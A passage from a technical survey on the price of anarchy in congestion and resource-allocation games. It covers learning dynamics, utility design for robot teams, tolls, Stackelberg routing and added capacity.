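In a game where agents do settle, the price of anarchy may be far too pessimistic, because learners may never reach the worst equilibrium. The three-agent game with a ratio of 5/2 is an example. In its bad equilibrium every agent takes a triple of resources, and in the optimum every agent takes a pair. Piliouras and colleagues suppose that each agent randomises and calculate what agent 1 would save by taking its pair:

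expected saving = 2q₂ + 2q₃

where q₂ and q₃ are the probabilities that agents 2 and 3 take their pairs. The saving is zero only if both of them are certain to take their triples. If either has even a 1 per cent chance of taking its pair, agent 1 does better with its own pair. The same holds for the other agents, so learners that start with any doubt at all move away from the bad equilibrium and towards the optimum.

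A small change to the costs hardly alters this. If each pair cost an extra 0.1, every agent would strictly prefer its triple at the bad equilibrium, and the price of anarchy would still be 15/6.3, or about 2.38. But an agent would prefer its triple only while the other two agents' probabilities of taking their pairs totalled less than 5 per cent. Agents that started anywhere else would probably end at the optimum.

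Piliouras and colleagues prove a similar result for Awerbuch and colleagues' road network, in which four agents taking detours produce a price of anarchy of 5/2. This bad equilibrium is like a mountain pass, with the optimum in the valley on one side and even more congested outcomes on the peaks. Learners may slow down near the equilibrium, but under a broad class of smooth learning rules, if they start at a random point, the probability that they stay there is zero.

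Equilibria in which agents randomise are also generally unstable in games with a potential. Suppose two agents each choose between two servers with equal probability. If one begins to favour server 1 slightly, the other does better on server 2, and they soon settle on different servers. However, "probability zero" assumes that the starting points are spread over all possibilities, and copies of the same program may start in the same state. If two copies both start with a 70 per cent chance of using server 1 and respond to average costs, both shift towards server 2 at the same rate until each uses either server with equal probability. Only chance differences in what they observe would then lead them to different servers.

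Instability also does not help if every equilibrium is bad, as in Pigou's example with a continuum of drivers. The price of stability therefore limits how good an outcome a designer can expect from agents that settle.

### The stability margin

Hill and colleagues study how firmly agents hold to their choices at a bad equilibrium. They use a measure called the stability margin:

S = (total extra cost if each agent switched alone to its option in the optimum) ÷ (social cost of the equilibrium)

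If there are several worst equilibria or optimal outcomes, the margin is the largest value among them. A margin of 0 means that every agent is indifferent between its current option and its option in the optimum. With a margin of 0.1, the switches to those optimal options would raise the agents' costs by a total of 10 per cent of the social cost.

A larger margin guarantees a better equilibrium. The costs after the separate switches add up to (1 + S) times the equilibrium cost. In a (λ, μ)-smooth game, they are also at most λ times the optimal cost plus μ times the equilibrium cost. Therefore

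equilibrium cost ≤ λ/(1 − μ + S) · optimal cost

For affine costs, λ is 5/3 and μ is 1/3, so the limit is 2.5 when the margin S is 0, about 2.17 when S is 0.1 and about 1.43 when S is 0.5. An equilibrium that costs 2.5 times the optimum must therefore have a margin of 0. No agent can gain by switching at an equilibrium, so none of the extra costs is negative, and they can total 0 only if each one is 0.

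Hill and colleagues attribute this formula to earlier work by Seaton and Brown, and add a linear program that gives tighter limits for some margins. The program also covers games with tolls, for which they prove the same indifference result. They conclude that worst-case games need finely tuned costs and are probably rare, and that agents could avoid the bad equilibria by randomising between equally good options.

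This can work in the two-driver version of Pigou's example, where one move from the worst equilibrium leads to the optimum. With 1,000 drivers, one move leads only to the other equilibrium, which is almost as bad. A designer who finds a small stability margin should therefore check what happens after the first few agents move.

### Costs with a negative term

The 5/2 limit applies to costs of the form ax + b only if b is not negative, which excludes some realistic costs. Piliouras and colleagues describe a machine that takes 1 second per task and needs a 1-second cool-down between tasks, so the cost of x tasks is 2x − 1 seconds. This is positive for one or more tasks, but b is −1. Fitting a line to measured delays can also give a negative b.

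Without the restriction, the price of anarchy has no upper limit, even for two agents and two identical servers. Suppose an agent's cost is 0.0001 if it is alone on a server and 0.01 if it shares. If the agents take separate servers, the total cost is 0.0002. If each chooses by tossing a fair coin, which is an equilibrium, they share a server half the time and the expected total is 0.0101, which is 50.5 times as much. This ratio grows without limit as the cost of being alone approaches zero. The 5/2 proof fails at the claim that b·y is at most (5/3)b·y, which is false when b is negative.

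Learners would almost never stay at this coin toss, but Piliouras and colleagues also give a game where some learners end up at a bad equilibrium. The game has two agents and two equilibria where they can settle, one with a cost of 1 for each agent and the other with a cost of 2. If the agents start from random probabilities and follow a continuous version of multiplicative weights, they reach the better equilibrium about 74 per cent of the time, and the average cost is 1.26 times the optimum. Subtracting 0.99 from every cost doesn't change the agents' behaviour, because the differences between their options stay the same. But the equilibria then have costs of 0.01 and 1.01, and the average cost becomes about 27 times the optimum.

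The subtraction in these examples leaves the avoidable cost unchanged, so they reveal a weakness of the ratio more than a danger in the games. Adding a constant lowers the ratio instead. If both roads in Pigou's example took ten minutes longer, the ratio would fall from 1.33 to 1.02, but the drivers would still waste 250 minutes. An operator who fits a cost curve to data should therefore report the avoidable cost, in minutes or money, as well as the ratio.

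### Learners that react too strongly

Equilibrium bounds can also greatly underestimate inefficiency. Piliouras and colleagues consider a continuum of agents choosing between two identical roads, each with delay x^p when it carries a share x of the traffic. The agents all use multiplicative weights with a constant step size. An even split is the only equilibrium and is also optimal, so the price of anarchy is 1, but whether the agents ever reach that split depends on how strongly they react.

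If a share x of the traffic is on road 1, the agents multiply their odds of taking it in the next round by

e^(−a·(x^p − (1 − x)^p))

The number a measures how strongly the agents react. When road 1 is busier, all the agents shift towards road 2 at the same time and may overshoot. Near the even split, each round multiplies the deviation from it by about 1 − ap/2^p. If a is less than 2^(p+1)/p, this factor lies between −1 and 1 and the deviation dies out. If a is greater, the deviation changes sign and grows in every round.

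Above this threshold, almost every starting point leads to a cycle of two rounds. Most agents take road 1 in one round and road 2 in the next. As a increases, the majority approaches all of the traffic, and the average social cost approaches 2^p times the optimum:

| Degree p | Threshold for a | Cost ratio as a grows | Worst equilibrium on any network, continuum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 1.33 |
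| 2 | 4 | 4 | 1.63 |
| 3 | 5.33 | 8 | 1.90 |
| 4 | 8 | 16 | 2.15 |

The last column grows only in proportion to p/ln p for large p, while the cost of the cycle grows exponentially. The limit of 2^p is the highest possible cost on two identical roads, reached when all the traffic is on one of them.

For p = 4, the power in the standard formula for road delay, the loss is already large at the threshold. Solving Piliouras and colleagues' equation for the cycle at a = 8 gives a majority of about 97 per cent and a cost of about 14 times the optimum. A stable cycle also exists somewhat below the threshold. At a = 7, agents that start near the even split settle there, but if 80 per cent start on one road, they end up in a cycle with a majority of about 94 per cent. A test that starts close to equilibrium would not detect this cycle.

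Whether real agents would exceed the threshold depends partly on how they measure delay. If they respond to raw delays, a is approximately the step size times N^p, where N is the amount of traffic. With p = 4, doubling the traffic makes a 16 times as large, so a step size that worked in a quiet trial could fail at rush hour. Learning theorists usually avoid this by dividing every delay by the largest possible delay. An agent at the threshold for p = 4 would then change its odds by a factor of about 3,000 if one road were full and the other empty, a response so strong that few designers would choose it.

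But the usual delay is only a sixteenth of that maximum, so an agent scaled in this way reacts weakly to ordinary differences. The threshold is much less extreme when measured against the usual delay. For p = 4, an agent reaches the threshold if it raises its odds of taking the faster road by 65 per cent when the roads differ by the usual delay. A designer who wanted a navigation program to respond quickly might well choose a stronger reaction.

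The cycle is consistent with the guarantee for no-regret learners because these agents have high regret. In a strong cycle, almost every agent is on the crowded road in every round. An agent that stayed on one road would meet the crowd only every other round, roughly halving its average delay. With a constant step size above the threshold, this regret never shrinks.

Programs that reduce their step size over time eventually drop below the threshold, but this may take too long to be useful. Piliouras and colleagues estimate that, if the step size shrinks in the usual way, the number of rounds needed grows at least in proportion to m^(2p) on a network with m routes. For ten routes and p = 4, that is on the order of 100 million rounds, or about three years at one round per second.

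On roads that differ, learning can also become chaotic, so that traffic never repeats a pattern and tiny differences at the start lead to entirely different behaviour. Piliouras and colleagues give an example with a different learning rule, in which the share of traffic on a road falls by the difference between its delay and the other road's. Road 2 always has a delay of 2/3. The delay on road 1 is 2x/3 up to a share x of 0.7, then rises steeply, at a rate of 5. If road 1 starts with a share of 0.1, its share moves to 0.7, then to 0.9, then back to 0.1. Li and Yorke proved that a rule of this kind with a three-round cycle also has cycles of every other length, and infinitely many starting points from which play never settles into any cycle. In this example, the average delay over the three-round cycle is about 1.7 times the optimum, compared with 1.33 times at the equilibrium, so chaos need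 not increase delay as much as the two-round cycle above.

Piliouras and colleagues cite work by Bielawski and others that found chaos even when groups of agents learn at different speeds. They also prove that play in a game with six agents and two options each can be chaotic even while swap regret shrinks as fast as possible, although this requires the agents to start in matching pairs. When they added tiny differences to the starting points in simulations, the agents left the chaotic pattern but ended in various cycles instead of an equilibrium.

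If jobs do not carry over between rounds, an operator can use records of the load on every resource to check whether the average-cost guarantee applies. The operator can estimate from them what each agent's cost would have been if it had always used the same option. If no agent would have done much better that way, the guarantee holds, up to the size of the regrets. If many would have, as in the two-road cycle, the agents are probably reacting too strongly, and a smaller step size may help more than extra capacity.

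## Computed bounds and the choice of agents' goals

A company that operates its own robots, sensors or delivery vehicles writes the objective that each machine maximises, so it can look for objectives whose equilibria are good for the whole team. Researchers call this utility design. Marden and Roughgarden, in *Generalized Efficiency Bounds In Distributed Resource Allocation*, contrast it with auction design. An auctioneer has to find out what the bidders want, but can then decide who gets what. A designer of robots already knows the robots' objectives, but has no central controller to assign tasks or to pick the best of several equilibria.

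If the robots' objective is the team's total welfare, the obvious choice, every robot needs to know what all the others are doing, which is often impossible. *Multiagent Coverage Problems* (Ramaswamy, Paccagnan and Marden, 2017) points out that even if the robots did know, the worst equilibrium could achieve only half of the optimum. Some objectives that use only local information have a better guarantee.

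### Scoring rules

In the standard model, each resource has a value v and produces welfare of v · w(j) when j agents use it, where w(1) = 1. Each of those agents receives a score of v · f(j), and every agent picks the set of resources that gives it the highest total score. The function w describes the task. The designer must choose f without knowing which resources will exist or which of them each agent can use.

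In a covering game, w(j) is 1 for any number of agents, because a second visit to the same site adds nothing. Three simple rules are:

| Rule | Score per unit of value | Covering game, with 1, 2 and 3 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | w(j) − w(j − 1) | 1, 0, 0 |
| Equal share | w(j)/j | 1, 1/2, 1/3 |
| Full value | 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

Under full value, an agent's score does not depend on what the other agents do. Under marginal contribution, a move changes an agent's score by exactly as much as it changes the team's welfare. No agent can gain by leaving the optimum, so it is always an equilibrium. If all agents can see how many others use each resource, every rule of this kind produces a congestion game with a potential, and the agents can always reach an equilibrium.

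### A covering game with two robots

Let s be the score each robot gets per unit of a site's value when both robots inspect that site. It is 0 under marginal contribution, 1/2 under equal share and 1 under full value.

A high s encourages crowding. Suppose robot 1 can inspect only site A, worth 10, while robot 2 can inspect either A or site B, worth 10s. If both inspect A, each scores 10s. Robot 2 would score the same at B, so this is an equilibrium. The team gets 10 out of a possible 10 + 10s, a ratio of 1/(1 + s).

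A low s can keep robots from taking over each other's sites even when doing so would help the team. Suppose sites A and B are worth 10 each, and sites C and D are worth 10(1 − s) each. Robot 1 can inspect either A alone or both B and C. Robot 2 can inspect either B alone or both A and D. If robot 1 is at A and robot 2 is at B, each scores 10. A robot that switched alone would score 10s at the site it now shared and 10(1 − s) at the other, for a total of 10. Neither robot gains by switching alone, so this is an equilibrium, and the team gets 20. If both switched, they would cover all four sites and the team would get 40 − 20s. The ratio of the equilibrium total to the best total is therefore 1/(2 − s).

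Marginal contribution achieves only half of the optimum in the four-site game, as does full value in the crowding game. Equal share (s = 1/2) achieves 2/3 in both. Therefore, no rule can guarantee two robots more than 2/3. Proving that equal share guarantees 2/3 requires showing that no game gives it a lower ratio.

### Finding the worst game with a linear program

*Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation* (Paccagnan, Chandan and Marden, 2018) showed how a computer can search all games of this kind at once. The method is a linear program, which maximises one weighted sum while keeping others within set limits. Computers can solve even large linear programs quickly.

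The search only has to cover games in which every agent has two options, its choice at the bad equilibrium and its choice in the optimum. Deleting an agent's other options cannot give it a reason to leave the equilibrium, and it leaves the optimum available.

In such a game, only three numbers matter for each resource: a agents use it only at the equilibrium, b agents use it only in the optimum, and x agents use it in both. The program adds up the values of all resources with the same a, x and b, and treats each total as an unknown. It fixes the equilibrium welfare at 1 and makes the optimal welfare as large as possible, subject to

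sum over all combinations of (total value) · [a · f(a + x) − b · f(a + x + 1)] ≥ 0

The bracket compares the scores agents would lose by leaving some resources with the scores they would gain by joining others. The price of anarchy is 1 divided by the highest optimal welfare the program finds.

This condition requires only that the agents would not gain in total by switching one at a time, whereas an equilibrium requires that no single agent would gain. The answer is the same under both conditions because one can split every resource into equal parts and rotate the agents through the different roles. Each agent then has the same gain or loss from switching, so if the total gain is not positive, no agent gains.

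With two robots in a covering game there are nine combinations, of which five matter. The slack in this table is the value of the bracket:

| Who uses the site | Slack per unit of value | Optimal welfare per unit of value |
|---|---|---|
| One robot at the equilibrium, the other in the optimum | 1 − s | 1 |
| Both at the equilibrium, one of them also in the optimum | s | 1 |
| Both at the equilibrium, neither in the optimum | 2s | 0 |
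| One at the equilibrium, neither in the optimum | 1 | 0 |
| Neither at the equilibrium, one in the optimum | −1 | 1 |

The optimum can be better than the equilibrium only if it covers sites that the equilibrium leaves empty, and each unit of value at those sites uses up one unit of slack. The optimal welfare is therefore at most 2 − s, 1 + s, 2s or 1 times the equilibrium welfare, depending on which of the first four kinds of site provides the slack. For s between 0 and 1, the largest of these is always 2 − s or 1 + s, so the four-site game and the crowding game are the worst cases, and equal share guarantees 2/3 of the optimal welfare.

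For 20 agents the program has 1,770 unknowns, regardless of the number of resources or options. An equivalent version has only two unknowns and 801 constraints. A second linear program finds the best rule by treating the scores as unknowns too. The scores would normally be multiplied by another unknown, and a linear program cannot contain such products. But multiplying all scores by the same positive number does not change any agent's choice, so the designer can set that other unknown to 1.

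Smoothness arguments cannot replace this method, because they cannot prove a guarantee above 1/2 for covering games, whatever the rule. *When Smoothness is Not Enough* (Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden, 2019) corrects the smoothness inequality for cases where the agents' costs do not add up to the social cost. In cost-minimization games, the corrected inequality gives the same exact values as the linear program, and these values also hold for the average play of no-regret learners.

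### The best rule for covering

Martin Gairing had already found the best rule for covering games by hand. Gairing (2010), in *Covering Games*, proved that it guarantees 1 − 1/e of the optimum, or about 0.632, for any number of agents, and that no rule can guarantee more. For ten agents, the scores for one to four agents on a site are 1, 0.418, 0.254 and 0.180, which lie between marginal contribution and equal share. The guarantees with full information are:

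| Number of agents | Marginal contribution | Equal share | Full value | Best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.63 |
| No limit | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.63 |

Unless P = NP, a central planner with a fast algorithm cannot guarantee more than 1 − 1/e of the optimum in every covering problem. In this sense, letting the agents decide does not lower the worst-case guarantee. But the agents have to reach an equilibrium, and Gairing showed that finding one can be computationally hard when the sites' values are arbitrary. Finding one is fast when the options have a simple structure, for example when each agent can pick any five items from its own list.

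Outside covering games, extra agents often add something, but less each time. Paccagnan and Marden (2018), in the second part of *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation*, studied vehicles that each hit a target with probability 0.8, so a second vehicle is useful if the first one misses. They also generated 100,000 random games with ten vehicles and eleven targets, in which each vehicle could choose between two targets, and found the worst equilibrium of each game by exhaustive search:

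| Rule | Exact worst case | Worst of 100,000 random games |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 0.556 | 0.715 |
| Equal share | 0.568 | 0.744 |
| Best rule | 0.688 | 0.802 |

The best rule for the worst case also outperformed equal share in ordinary cases, which the theory does not guarantee. In a second simulation, 100 mobile network cells each stored up to five of 1,000 popular files. The best rule again outperformed equal share, on average and in the worst cases. In the setting that Paccagnan and Marden examined most closely, the cells settled after at most 11 rounds of updates.

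### Improving the worst equilibrium harms the best one

Gairing's rule improves the worst equilibrium by giving agents some credit for joining a site that others already cover, but this credit can also draw them away from the optimum. Suppose ten agents can all use a site worth 1, and nine of them each have a private site worth slightly less than 0.065. Under Gairing's rule, an agent at the shared site scores 0.065 when all ten are there and more when fewer are. Every agent therefore prefers the shared site, so the only equilibrium has a welfare of 1. If the nine agents used their private sites, welfare would be nearly 1.585, so even the best equilibrium achieves only 63 per cent of the optimum. Under marginal contribution, agents would score nothing for joining a site that another agent already covers, so they would spread out.

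Ramaswamy and colleagues proved that this conflict is unavoidable for rules that never give a higher score when more agents are present. Their formulas give these guarantees when the number of agents has no limit:

| Scores with 1, 2, 3, … agents | Price of anarchy | Price of stability |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, … (marginal contribution) | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1, 1/3, 0, … | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 1, 0.42, 0.25, … (Gairing's rule) | 0.63 | 0.63 |
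| 1, 1/2, 1/3, … (equal share) | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With many agents, equal share is a poor choice by either measure. Marginal contribution is best if the designer can steer the agents towards a good equilibrium. Some learning rules tend to find the best equilibrium, but Marden and Roughgarden warn that the time these rules need may grow exponentially with the size of the game. If the agents might settle at any equilibrium, Gairing's rule is safer.

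The conflict also exists for costs. In *Optimal Price of Anarchy in Cost-Sharing Games*, Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden (2019) computed the price of anarchy for 20 agents under different rules. When delay is proportional to use and agents minimise their own delay, the price of anarchy has the familiar limit of 2.5. If each agent also counts all the delay it causes others, the optimum becomes an equilibrium, but the worst equilibrium can have 3 times the optimal total delay. The best rule lowers the limit to about 2.01. Counting the delay to others would remove the loss completely in a continuum of agents, but that result is a poor guide for a small team.

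More information can resolve the conflict in covering games. Ramaswamy and colleagues consider agents that each use one site. If agent 1 takes over agent 2's site, agent 2 can move to another site, perhaps displacing agent 3, and so on until an agent covers an empty site. Suppose each agent knows the value of the best empty site that such a chain could reach. If that value is no higher than that of the best site the agent could cover without sharing, the agent uses marginal contribution. Otherwise it uses Gairing's rule, which gives it some credit for choosing a site that another agent already covers. This combination guarantees at least 1 − 1/e of the optimal value at the worst equilibrium and makes the best equilibrium optimal.

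Agents can also choose in groups. In *Collaborative Decision-Making and the k-Strong Price of Anarchy in Common Interest Games*, Ferguson, Paccagnan and colleagues (2023) let any group of up to k agents change their choices together if this raises total welfare. In covering games, the guaranteed share of the best possible welfare rises from about 1/2 when agents move alone to 1 when all of them can move together. But the number of alternatives to compare grows exponentially with the size of the group.

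### When agents cannot see one another

The rules so far require each agent to know how many others use a resource. Singh and Brown assume instead that each agent counts only the agents it can observe, and let the designer give different agents different rules.

They prove that in covering games a single missing link limits the guarantee to 1/2, for any rules and any team size. Suppose robot 1 can inspect only site A, while robot 2 can inspect A or B. Both sites are worth 10, and robot 2 cannot see robot 1. Robot 2 counts only itself at either site, so any rule gives it the same score at both. If it goes to A, the team gets 10 out of a possible 20. If A were worth slightly more than B, the only equilibrium would have both robots at A.

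The guarantee does not always get worse when more links are missing. Singh and Brown prove that marginal contribution still guarantees 1/2 if at least one agent in every pair can see the other. For example, if 100 agents choose in a fixed order and each sees only those before it, 4,950 links are missing, but the guarantee is the same as with one missing link.

The guarantee falls if some agents cannot see any others. Singh and Brown call such an agent blind if the others can still see it, and isolated if they cannot. Suppose three robots in a team of ten cannot see any other robot. If at least one of the three is blind rather than isolated, marginal contribution guarantees 1/4, and no other rule can guarantee more. In the worst case, all three choose a site that another robot already covers, although each has an equally valuable site it could cover instead. If all three are isolated, marginal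 contribution guarantees only 1/5, and the best possible guarantee is between 1/5 and 1/4.

When a team splits into groups that can see only their own members, the guarantee depends on the number of groups, not their size. With three such groups, the marginal contribution rule guarantees at least 1/4, and no rule can guarantee more than 1/3. A designer who expects radio failures should try to keep the team in a few large groups rather than many small ones.

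### Tasks that need several agents

Some tasks have increasing returns, so each extra agent adds at least as much as the one before. Marginal contribution can then keep a team on the wrong task. Suppose j robots on a task worth v produce v · j². Ten robots on a task worth 1 produce 100, and each has a marginal contribution of 100 − 81 = 19. If another task worth 19 is available, a robot that moved there alone would also score 19, so none has a reason to move, although all ten would produce 1,900 at the other task. Under full value, each robot scores 1 at its current task and 19 at the other, so they all move.

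Singh and Brown prove that full value is optimal for every task with increasing returns, whichever agents can see each other. With n agents, it guarantees n/w(n) of the best possible welfare. No rule can guarantee more, because the agents may all be working alone. Suppose each of the ten robots has its own task worth 1, and nobody has started a shared task that is also worth 1. A robot that moved to the shared task would be alone there too, so it would score the same under any rule. The team produces 10 instead of 100.

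Full value always achieves this ratio, because each agent picks the option with the highest total value regardless of what the others do. With increasing returns, a group produces at least as much as its members would separately, so the welfare at equilibrium is at least the sum of the values of the agents' options. The optimal welfare is at most w(n)/n times the same sum for the options used in the optimum. That sum cannot exceed the sum at equilibrium, where every agent has its most valuable option.

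The agents use no information about each other, so a communication failure changes nothing. Paccagnan and Marden showed that equal share gives the same guarantee when all agents can see each other. But even the best guarantee is weak for large teams. With w(j) = j², it is 1/10 for ten agents and 1/100 for a hundred, so a team that depends on joint work may need a way to move together.

### Computed patterns and games that never settle

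Singh and Brown have no general formula for tasks with diminishing returns other than covering. They extended the linear program to any pattern of missing links, and it gives the exact price of anarchy for one pattern, task and set of rules at a time. Agents that see the same others and are seen by the same others can share a rule, which keeps the program small. With five blind and ten normal agents, the program has about 207,000 constraints. It would have about a billion if all 15 agents differed in which others they see or are seen by.

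Singh and Brown ran the program for welfare of the form w(j) = j^d, with teams of around 15 agents that included some blind or isolated ones. The best rule for full information remained close to optimal after communication failures. Marginal contribution did slightly better than this rule when extra agents added little (d = 0.25), but worse when they added more (d = 0.75). Teams with isolated agents had lower guarantees than teams with the same number of blind agents. Each computed value is exact, but nobody has proved that these patterns hold for other teams or tasks. A designer can run the program for a particular team instead of relying on the patterns.

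Some patterns of missing links also leave the agents with no equilibrium unless they randomise. Suppose three robots use marginal contribution and choose between two equally valuable sites. Robot 1 sees only robot 2, robot 2 sees only robot 3, and robot 3 sees only robot 1. Each prefers the site without the robot it sees. At least two robots must share a site, and one of those two sees the other and moves, so the robots never settle. This does little harm here, because once the robots cover both sites, no such move leaves a site empty.

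The published guarantees do not cover games like this. Singh and Brown assign a ratio of 1 to any game without an equilibrium in which no agent randomises, so such games cannot lower the computed price of anarchy, however badly the agents perform. This doesn't affect the results for increasing returns or for teams of blind, isolated and normal agents, where such an equilibrium always exists. But it limits the guarantee of 1/2 for networks in which at least one agent in every pair sees the other, such as the three robots above. A designer of such a network should first check that the agents will settle, for instance by making sure that the links do not form a loop.

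## Proofs about tolls, partial control and delegation

A road authority or a cloud provider cannot set the objectives of the agents that use its system, but it can charge them, control part of the traffic, add capacity, or persuade agents to give some weight to the group's welfare. All four measures have proven benefits, but most of the proofs assume a particular kind of network or a designer who knows a lot about the agents.

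### Tolls on Pigou's roads

A marginal-cost toll charges each driver for the delay it causes others. With x drivers on Pigou's narrow road, the toll is worth x/1000 minutes, so the road costs a driver

x/1000 (own delay) + x/1000 (toll) = x/500

and the wide road still costs 1. The two are equal at x = 500, which is the planner's split. A fixed toll worth half a minute would have the same effect, but the authority would need to know the optimum in advance to set it.

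However, each driver still loses the equivalent of a full minute, either as delay on the wide road or as half a minute of delay plus a toll worth another half. The authority collects the whole gain, worth 250 minutes, so drivers benefit only if it returns some of the money.

Marginal-cost tolls produce the optimum on any network if the agents are negligibly small and all value time equally. In *The Effectiveness of Stackelberg Strategies and Tolls for Network Congestion Games*, Swamy credits this result to Pigou and a more formal version of it to Beckmann and others.

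### Tolls for a few agents

A marginal-cost toll has the same effect as a rule that makes agents count the delay they cause others, so it too can make the equilibria of atomic games worse. Paccagnan, Chandan and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games*, give an example with two drivers who start in different places and share a destination. Every road's delay equals the number of drivers on it. The worst equilibrium has a total delay of 2 without tolls and 6 with them.

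These figures arise if each driver has a direct road and a detour of three roads that ends with the other's direct road. If both take their detours, each is alone on three roads, so it has a delay of 3 and pays no toll. A driver that switched to its direct road would share it with the other, for a delay of 2 and a toll of 1, so its total would still be 3 and it would gain nothing. Without the toll it would switch, because its delay would fall from 3 to 2.

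Paccagnan and colleagues used a linear program, like the one for scoring rules, to find the best local toll, which depends only on a road's own delay function and its number of users. For delays that are polynomials with no negative coefficients, the price of anarchy is:

| Degree | No toll | Marginal-cost toll | Best fixed local toll | Best local toll | Global toll |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 3.00 | 2.15 | 2.012 | 2 |
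| 2 | 9.58 | 13.00 | 5.33 | 5.101 | 5 |
| 3 | 41.5 | 57.4 | 18.4 | 15.55 | 15 |
| 4 | 268 | 391 | 89.4 | 55.5 | 52 |

The global tolls come from earlier work and require knowledge of the whole network and its users. Local tolls do almost as well, and they remain valid when drivers change destination or the authority adds a road. A fixed toll, which doesn't vary with traffic, is simpler still. For a road with delay ax² + bx + c, the best fixed toll is 3a.

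With affine delays, no local toll can guarantee a price of anarchy below 2.012, the limit for identical servers with restricted access. Such servers have identical local tolls, and Paccagnan and colleagues note that identical tolls do not remove the worst equilibrium.

In these results, the network can change as the number of agents grows. On a fixed network, marginal-cost tolls become optimal as that number grows.

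### When agents value money differently

A money toll affects drivers differently depending on how much they value their time. A 50-cent toll on Pigou's narrow road produces the optimum, a total travel time of 750 minutes, if everyone values a minute at $1. If everyone values it at $2, 750 drivers stay on the narrow road and the total is 812.5 minutes.

Tolls can still produce the optimum when users differ in this way. Earlier work had shown that such tolls exist for negligibly small agents, and Swamy proved that they also exist if each agent can divide its traffic between routes. They may not exist for larger agents that must each use a single route. To set the tolls, a designer may also need to know who is on each road.

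Fujishima (2025), in *From Aggregate Observations to Social Optimum*, considers a planner who can count vehicles but cannot see how their drivers value time. The paper's example, rescaled, has 1,200 drivers and two identical roads, each with a delay of x/120 minutes when x drivers use it. Half the drivers value a minute at $0.50 and half at $1.50. Without tolls, the traffic splits evenly and everyone's delay is 5 minutes, which costs the drivers $6,000 in total. The lowest possible total is $5,750, with 500 of the drivers who value a minute at $1.50 on road 1 and everyone else on road 2.

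Even a planner who could see every driver might fail to reach this outcome with marginal-cost tolls. If both roads carry the same mix of drivers, an extra driver causes $5 worth of delay on either road. Both roads then have the same toll and the same delay, so no driver has a reason to switch.

Fujishima's planner instead calculates the optimum in advance and sets tolls as if each road already had its optimal mix of drivers. It charges for road 1 as if everyone there valued a minute at $1.50, and for road 2 as if the average were $0.64. When the traffic is evenly split, the tolls are $7.50 and $3.21, so drivers begin to leave road 1. As road 2 fills up, the high-value drivers have more to gain from returning, and the traffic settles at the optimum. The tolls are then $6.25 and $3.75, which equal the value of the delay an extra driver would cause on each road.

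Fujishima proved that this works from any starting point where both groups use both roads, if each group gradually shifts towards the road that costs it less. The proof covers only two groups and two separate roads with linear delays. The planner also has to know each group's size and how it values time, which Fujishima suggests estimating from wage data. Under ordinary marginal-cost tolls, traffic would rarely get stuck at the even mix, because almost any small disturbance would move it away. The scheme's main practical advantage is therefore that it needs only traffic counts.

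### Controlling part of the traffic

In Stackelberg routing, a designer controls a share α of the traffic and routes it first, then the selfish agents respond. If the designer controls 250 of Pigou's drivers, it should send them all to the wide road. The other 750 take the narrow road, and total travel time falls from 1,000 to 812.5 minutes. Controlling 500 drivers is enough to reach the optimum.

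The designer also has to use its control well. A simple strategy called SCALE splits the controlled traffic between the roads in the same proportions as the optimum. With 250 controlled drivers, SCALE puts 125 on each road. The other 750 all choose the narrow road, and the total travel time is about 891 minutes.

A better strategy on parallel roads is to start by filling the roads that are slowest in the optimum. Bonifaci, Harks and Schäfer (2010), in *Stackelberg Routing in Arbitrary Networks*, credit Roughgarden with proving that the total delay is then at most 1/α times the optimum, however steeply delays rise. With affine delays, it is at most 4/(3 + α) times the optimum.

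The proof of the 1/α bound is short if the controlled traffic exactly fills the slowest roads to their optimal level. At least one of the other roads then carries no more traffic than in the optimum, so the selfish agents' delay is at most the optimal delay on that road. This is no more than the delay on any controlled road, so the selfish agents have no reason to join the controlled traffic, and their delay is at most its average delay. The controlled traffic, a share α of all traffic, contributes at most the optimal total delay. The remaining share therefore adds at most (1 − α)/α times the optimal total delay, which makes the combined delay at most 1/α times the optimum.

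Whether such a limit exists, however, depends on the network's layout. Swamy proved a limit of 1 + 1/α for series-parallel networks, which consist of smaller networks joined end to end or side by side. Bonifaci and colleagues proved that no such limit holds for all networks. In their examples, the ratio grows with the size of the network under every strategy, even if the designer controls 99 per cent of the traffic.

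These examples need steep delays. With affine delays the ratio never exceeds 4/3 even without control, and SCALE improves on this in any network. *Stackelberg Routing of Autonomous Cars in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks* (2022) gives its limit as

(1 + s)²/(1 + 2s), where s = √(1 − α)

which is about 1.21 if the designer controls half the traffic. The paper also adapts SCALE to roads where autonomous cars make up the controlled share.

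All these results assume the controller wants to reduce the total delay. *The Price of Selfish Stackelberg Leadership in a Network Game* (2007) considers a leader that routes first for its own benefit. Suppose two delivery firms each route 500 vehicles on Pigou's roads to minimise their own fleet's delay. If they choose at the same time, each sends about 333 vehicles down the narrow road, and the total delay is 778 minutes. If firm 1 commits first, it sends all 500 down the narrow road, and firm 2 responds by sending only 250. Firm 1's delay falls from 389 to 375 minutes, but the total rises to 812.5.

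### Extra capacity

Roughgarden and Tardos proved that selfish traffic never has a higher total delay than optimally routed traffic of twice the volume. This holds for a continuum of agents on any network, provided that delays never fall as traffic rises.

The proof starts with the delay on every road fixed at its equilibrium level. Twice the traffic would then take at least twice the equilibrium total travel time, because the selfish agents already use their fastest routes. Once delays vary with traffic again, a planner can save time only on roads that carry less traffic than at equilibrium, because only those become faster. The saving on each of these roads is at most that road's share of the equilibrium total, so all the savings together are at most one equilibrium total. The doubled traffic therefore still takes at least as long in total as the equilibrium traffic.

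For communication links where delay is 1/(capacity − traffic), the result implies that doubling every link's capacity is at least as good as coordinating traffic perfectly. A link with doubled capacity has half the delay that the original would have with half the traffic. Selfish traffic on the faster links therefore has the same total delay as half that traffic routed selfishly on the original links, which the result shows is no more than the original optimum. The factor of two resembles the one for no-regret queues.

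Even where partial control cannot limit the price of anarchy by itself, it can reduce the capacity needed. Bonifaci and colleagues found a strategy for which a factor of 1 + √(1 − α) is enough on any network. The factor is about 1.71 if the designer controls half the traffic and 1.5 if it controls three quarters.

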